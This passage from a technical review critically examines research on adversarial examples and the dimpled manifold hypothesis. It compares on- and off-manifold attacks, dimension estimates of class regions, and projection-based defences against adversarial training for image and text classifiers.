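Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are more powerful than off-manifold ones. That holds when both use the same number of directions, but testing the hypothesis requires a different comparison. If the manifold has 500 dimensions, an off-manifold attack can use all 2,572 remaining directions, not just 500 of them. Both restricted attacks approached the unrestricted result as Xiao and colleagues gave them more directions, so the number of off-manifold directions could more than make up for a gentler slope in each.

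The choice of 500 directions also matters, because more than half of these "on-manifold" directions would be off-manifold by either of two other standards. Shamir and colleagues used 128 dimensions for CIFAR10, and Melamed and colleagues counted 216 directions that hold 95% of the variance. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), a thesis that compares its measurements with the dimpled manifold model, found that the principal directions with the most variance contribute very little to adversarial perturbations. Individually, the directions in the middle of the variance ranking contribute most. Much of the damage from the 500-direction attack may come from this middle group, but Xiao and colleagues did not test fewer than 500 directions.

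The 22% figure is more interesting for the dimpled account because natural images hardly vary in the last 500 directions, yet an attack confined to those directions still reduced accuracy by 70 percentage points. So the network's output has a substantial slope in directions where the data provide little reason for one, unless the tiny variations there predict the class.

Xiao and colleagues also analysed an idealised problem in which each class is normally distributed and the best classifier divides each coordinate by its variance, as in the earlier two-coordinate example. As the variance in some direction approaches zero, the harm from an unrestricted attack grows without limit, while the harm from an attack along the manifold stays finite. This result matches Shamir and colleagues' claim that the shortest attack leaves the manifold. It also implies that low-variance directions should be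 the most vulnerable, but Xiao and colleagues measured the opposite on CIFAR10.

The likely reason is that real networks never get near the ideal weights, because gradient descent learns so slowly in low-variance directions. Even that doesn't rescue the theory as a guide to real training. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* reports that longer training, or a second-order optimiser, makes networks considerably more robust without any adversarial training. If the theory described real networks, getting closer to the ideal weights should make them more fragile. (Batch normalisation, a common rescaling step inside networks, suppressed the improvement.)

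A further result from the same analysis concerns adversarial training. If the data have variance λ in some direction, adversarial training amounts to training on data whose variance there is larger by a factor of

1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ)),

where L is larger for weaker attacks. With Lλ = 100 the variance grows by 2%, and with Lλ = 1 it grows by 162%. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR10, where perturbations against adversarially trained networks added variance mainly in the directions that had least of it. This fits the claim that adversarial training acts mostly off the manifold.

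Their direct test of an adversarially trained network is harder to use as evidence. Attacks restricted to 1,000 directions left the network with 58.74% and 66.43% accuracy, but an unrestricted attack left it with 73.22%. A restricted attack can't lower accuracy more than an unrestricted one under the same size limit, so either the limits differed or some of the figures are wrong.

### Photographs on an exactly known manifold

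Sorting directions by variance treats the manifold as flat. An image generator gives a curved manifold, made up of all the images it can produce from short codes. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, used a generator to build OM-ImageNet, a dataset of realistic images whose manifold is known exactly. They trained StyleGAN on photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes. For each of 76,680 photographs, they searched for the code whose output looked most like it, and replaced the photograph with that output. Every image in OM-ImageNet lies on the generator's manifold, so the dataset has no autoencoder error.

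They trained ResNet-50 networks on these images in four ways and tested each network against two attacks. The pixel attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, and the on-manifold attack could change each entry of the code by up to 0.02.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under the pixel attack | Under the on-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Adversarial, pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
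| Adversarial, on-manifold attacks | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Adversarial, both kinds | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

This is very good evidence that ordinary networks are fragile along the manifold too. It doesn't show which attack moves the image less, because a change of 0.02 in a code can't be compared with a change of 4/255 in a pixel. A small change in the code can move the image a long way, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge about their own attacks of this type. They found much the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR10. Their ImageNet results are almost identical to those of Lin and colleagues, so these results aren't separate evidence.

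Vulnerability to on-manifold attacks and vulnerability to pixel attacks are largely independent. On-manifold training raised accuracy under on-manifold attacks a hundredfold but gave practically no protection against pixel attacks. Pixel training helped a great deal against pixel attacks but only a little against on-manifold ones. This is roughly what one would expect if pixel training mainly deepens the dimples, since deeper dimples move the decision boundary away from the manifold without changing where it crosses the manifold.

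The third row of the table is also relevant to the looser version of the non-robust features account, in which slopes are steep off the manifold because the network uses fine detail that an autoencoder discards. OM-ImageNet images have no detail outside the generator's surface. A network trained on them, and made more robust along that surface, still failed on nearly every image under the pixel attack. Steep slopes off the manifold therefore don't seem to require predictive detail there. The evidence is weaker because Lin and colleagues didn't measure the directions of the pixel perturbations, some of which may run along the surface further than the code limit allowed.

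The theory in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* implies that adversarial training in pixel space should eliminate off-manifold attacks. This training surrounds every image with a full n-dimensional ball of perturbed versions, so the training data no longer have fewer dimensions than the input space. The pixel-trained network of Lin and colleagues still misclassified 61% of images under pixel attacks, though about 27 percentage points of that are errors it also makes on clean images. Either the prediction holds only for perfect training, or most of the remaining attacks move images along the manifold.

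### What happens in the hidden layers

A perturbation that is tiny in pixels may grow as the image passes through a network's layers. In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) ran attacked images through two MNIST networks and one CIFAR10 network. At each layer, they compared the activations (the neurons' outputs) with those of the training images.

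They approximated the manifold of a class by taking the training activations nearest to the attacked image's activation, together with all weighted averages of them. Distances in layers of different sizes aren't comparable, so they converted the distances back to pixels. To do this, they found the weighted average closest to the attacked image's activation, applied the same weights to the original training images, and measured how far the blended image was from the correct class and from the wrong one.

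The results depended on the attack. Images attacked with PGD, which limited the largest change to any pixel, moved to the wrong class, in some networks well before the last layer. Near the last hidden layer, images from attacks that minimised the Euclidean length or the sum of the pixel changes often still had more neighbours from the correct class than from the wrong one. Pócoš and colleagues conclude that the cause of misclassification can differ with the type of attack.

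A simpler explanation is that the perturbations differed in length. On CIFAR10, the PGD perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 1.46, compared with 0.21 for the attack that minimised this length. The PGD examples were therefore about seven times as far from the original images, and probably well past the boundary, while the minimal attack stopped soon after crossing it. An image that has only just crossed the boundary should still resemble its own class in most layers. Perturbations of equal length would be needed to separate the effect of the norm from the effect of length.

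Pócoš and colleagues also found that attacked images mixed with ordinary test images in most layers. This mostly reflects how small the perturbations are, so it is weak evidence that adversarial examples stay on the manifold. Two CIFAR10 images are typically about 19 apart, so an image moved by 0.21 stays among its neighbours even if it moves perpendicular to the manifold. By contrast, noise patterns that a network classified with at least 95% confidence stayed apart from the test images in every layer, as one would expect of inputs far from the data.

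Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, asked in which layer adversarial examples are furthest off the manifold. At each layer, they defined the manifold as the principal directions needed to reconstruct normal activations to a chosen accuracy, and counted an attacked input as off-manifold if its reconstruction was less accurate than that. The off-manifold share was highest in the first layer for three image classifiers and three text-generating language models, but in the last layer for BERT and RoBERTa, which encode text rather than generate it.

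They use this difference to explain why adversarial training usually makes image classifiers much more robust but less accurate, whereas it makes models like BERT only a little more robust and sometimes more accurate. Perturbations enter at the first layer, where they are mostly off-manifold for images and more on-manifold for BERT. On this explanation, training on off-manifold examples would improve robustness, and training on on-manifold examples would improve accuracy. This fits the results of Lin and colleagues, in which clean accuracy rose with on-manifold training and fell with pixel training.

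Altinisik and colleagues found that the off-manifold share of an adversarial perturbation closely follows the intrinsic dimension of a layer divided by its number of neurons. That ratio also determines how far off the manifold a random perturbation would be. The study did not include random perturbations for comparison, so it is a weak test of the dimpled account. Its result supports the idea that spare dimensions matter, but not that networks become especially sensitive to them.

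### Do the regions around the data fill the space?

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all inputs to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 90%. They sampled this set by starting from images of uniform random noise instead of photographs and following the network's gradient from each until the probability passed the threshold. They used up to a million samples per class and estimated the set's dimension in two ways.

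The participation ratio is based on the variances λ₁, …, λₙ of the samples along their principal directions:

(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

If m directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is m. If the variance is uneven, the ratio can be much lower than the number of directions in use. For example, one direction with variance 100 and 99 directions with variance 1 give a ratio of only 3.9. The ratio therefore describes how evenly a cloud of points spreads out, which isn't quite the same as its dimension.

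The second estimator divides the distance from each sample to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. On a d-dimensional surface, the share of samples for which this ratio exceeds μ should be μ⁻ᵈ. The share with a ratio above 1.1 is therefore 39% in 10 dimensions and less than one in 10,000 in 100 dimensions. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues treat the high dimension estimates as lower bounds.

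| Network | Input dimension n | Participation ratio, network's class | Nearest neighbours, network's class | Participation ratio, natural images | Nearest neighbours, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | at least 412 | about 10 | about 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 | about 45 |
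| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured | about 20 | not measured |

CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, matched a string of gibberish to a set of images about as high-dimensional as the set for "a photo of a bedroom". The often-quoted contrast between 3,060 and 20 dimensions mixes the two estimators. Using the same estimator for both figures gives 3,060 against 10, or at least 500 against 20.

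To support their argument that so large a set must lie close to every image, Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model in which the set is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is about

(n − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − r})²,

where r is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. In their CIFAR10-sized simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. That is a big reduction, but a squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7, more than twenty times the average adversarial distance that Shamir and colleagues measured on CIFAR10. High dimension alone doesn't bring the wrong class anywhere near as close as it really is.

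A deeper problem is that the dimension estimates describe the shape of the particular cloud of samples, which depends heavily on where the samples started, rather than the whole set of images above the 90% threshold. That set has the full n dimensions for every network, robust or fragile. A network's probabilities change continuously with the input, so any image above the threshold is surrounded by a small ball of images that are also above it. The set of images that people recognise as a cat also has n dimensions, because people still recognise a cat through faint noise.

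For the standard network, the samples hardly had to move from the starting noise. A million images of uniform noise with 3,072 entries each would give a participation ratio of about 3,063. The reported value is about 3,060, so it may describe the noise more than the network.

A published criticism of the work reached a similar conclusion by experiment. Its author started from images of a single colour instead of noise, and the two estimates for the network's class dropped to about 3 and 13. Three numbers specify a colour, so if the colours varied, the 3 may again be the dimension of the starting images. The critic also raised both estimates for human-recognisable pictures to about 250 by adding noise around a recognisable object. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) complain more generally that researchers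 rarely check the assumptions behind high-dimensional explanations against real networks.

Salvatore and colleagues' strongest evidence for their theory is a comparison of 18 CIFAR10 networks. The more robust a network was, the lower the estimated dimension of its classes, down to a participation ratio of about 250. In the most robust networks, a few classes had ratios of around 100, and samples from them looked recognisably like horses, dogs or deer. The starting point can't explain this pattern, since every network started from the same kind of noise. But robustness may lower the estimated dimension, rather than low dimension making a network robust. A robust network's output changes slowly as its input changes, so the noise must change a lot before the network becomes confident. If these large changes add the same broad, image-like patterns to every sample, they will concentrate the variance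 in fewer directions and lower the ratio.

High-dimensional classes are compatible with the dimpled picture, but also with vertical walls and with a classifier that is perfectly robust near the data. The regions of pseudo-images that Shamir and colleagues place above and below the manifold would have full dimension, and random samples from them would look like noise. But the sine classifier with a = 0 also has full-dimensional regions, and its boundary consists of vertical walls far from the training images.

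Salvatore and colleagues also made a less prominent but more useful measurement of how far natural images and random noise had to move before a network confidently called them trucks. Across many networks, the two distances were strongly correlated, and the distance from natural images was only slightly shorter. If the boundary were close to natural images mainly because training had pulled it there, it should be much closer to them than to noise, which the networks weren't trained on. The comparison is imperfect because it uses the distance to 90% confidence in one class, not the distance to the nearest boundary. Still, it is evidence against the clinging phase as the main reason boundaries are close, and is consistent with the earlier calculation that even a random boundary passes near almost every point.

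### Undoing an attack by projection

If adversarial perturbations point off the manifold, moving an attacked image back to the nearest point on the manifold should remove most of the perturbation and restore the correct label. Measurements by Shamir and colleagues support this for an attacker who doesn't expect the projection, since the on-manifold part of the perturbations they measured had little effect on the network's output.

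But projection would remove most of a random perturbation too, so its success is no evidence of dimples.

An attacker who knows about the projection can perturb the image along the manifold instead. Under the linear approximation used earlier, projecting before classifying leaves only the on-manifold part of the gradient, so even a perfect projection increases the distance to the boundary only by a factor of R. Based on figures from Shamir and colleagues, the distance would grow about sixfold for photographs, and the perturbation on ImageNet would still be too small to notice.

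Even a perfect projection would not protect the ordinary network in Lin and colleagues' experiment from their on-manifold attack. The attack produces images that lie exactly on the generator's surface, so projection would return them unchanged, and the network would still classify only 0.26% of them correctly. A defender would also have to make the classifier robust along the manifold, and their on-manifold training reached only 27.53% accuracy against the attack. The 2021 prediction about projection can therefore be correct for ordinary perturbations even though projection fails as a defence.

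Researchers had built defences on this idea before the dimpled manifold paper. MagNet (2017) passed inputs through autoencoders, rejected inputs that looked too far from normal data, and replaced the rest with their reconstructions. Defense-GAN (2018) searched an image generator's outputs for the one closest to the input and classified that instead. Shamir and colleagues cite both as work that used the off-manifold nature of adversarial examples. Xiao and colleagues note that later work showed that some defences that preprocess the input are useless. Such defences can seem strong because they hide the gradient that an attack needs. Pócoš and colleagues say this effect accounts for most of the apparent progress in defences generally.

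Diffusion purification, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a more capable kind of projection. It adds some noise to the input and uses a diffusion model to remove that noise, ideally along with the perturbation. The method has a sound geometric basis because a diffusion model's corrections point back toward the manifold, but it is hard to evaluate. The added noise makes the output random, and the denoising takes many steps, so an attack may fail only because it couldn't follow the gradient through them. In theory, purification also can't correct an attacked image that already lies on the manifold, which is true of any projection.

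According to Salvatore and colleagues, the leading methods on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, use diffusion models to generate extra images for adversarial training rather than to clean the inputs. In their comparison, one of the most robust CIFAR10 networks kept 71% accuracy under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255, while the standard network's accuracy fell to 0%.

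Altinisik and colleagues directly compare projection with adversarial training, although for text. They attacked classifiers by replacing words, for example with synonyms. One defence they tested, TMD, projects a model's last-layer activations onto an estimated manifold before classification. Their own method, SMAAT, applies adversarial training at the layer where the intrinsic dimension is lowest, without any projection. The figures are average accuracies under three attacks on one set of news articles (AGNEWS) and two of reviews.

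| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, projection (TMD) | Attacked, adversarial training (SMAAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AGNEWS | 94.5% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 73.5% |
| BERT, IMDB | 92.2% | 8.7% | 38.9% | 67.4% |
| BERT, YELP | 97.0% | 8.0% | 35.4% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa, AGNEWS | 94.7% | 30.5% | 59.7% | 76.9% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 94.0% | 3.8% | 59.6% | 72.9% |
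| RoBERTa, YELP | 97.9% | 15.7% | 63.6% | 82.6% |

Projection recovered between 31% and 62% of the accuracy lost to the attacks and lowered accuracy on clean text by less than two percentage points. This resembles the partial success that Shamir and colleagues reported for images, and Altinisik and colleagues likewise suggest that errors in the estimated manifold limit TMD. SMAAT uses the intrinsic dimension only to choose a layer, so it doesn't need to locate the manifold, and it did better than TMD in all six comparisons. TMD may also be limited because replacing a word with a synonym usually produces another ordinary sentence, which even an exact projection would leave unchanged.
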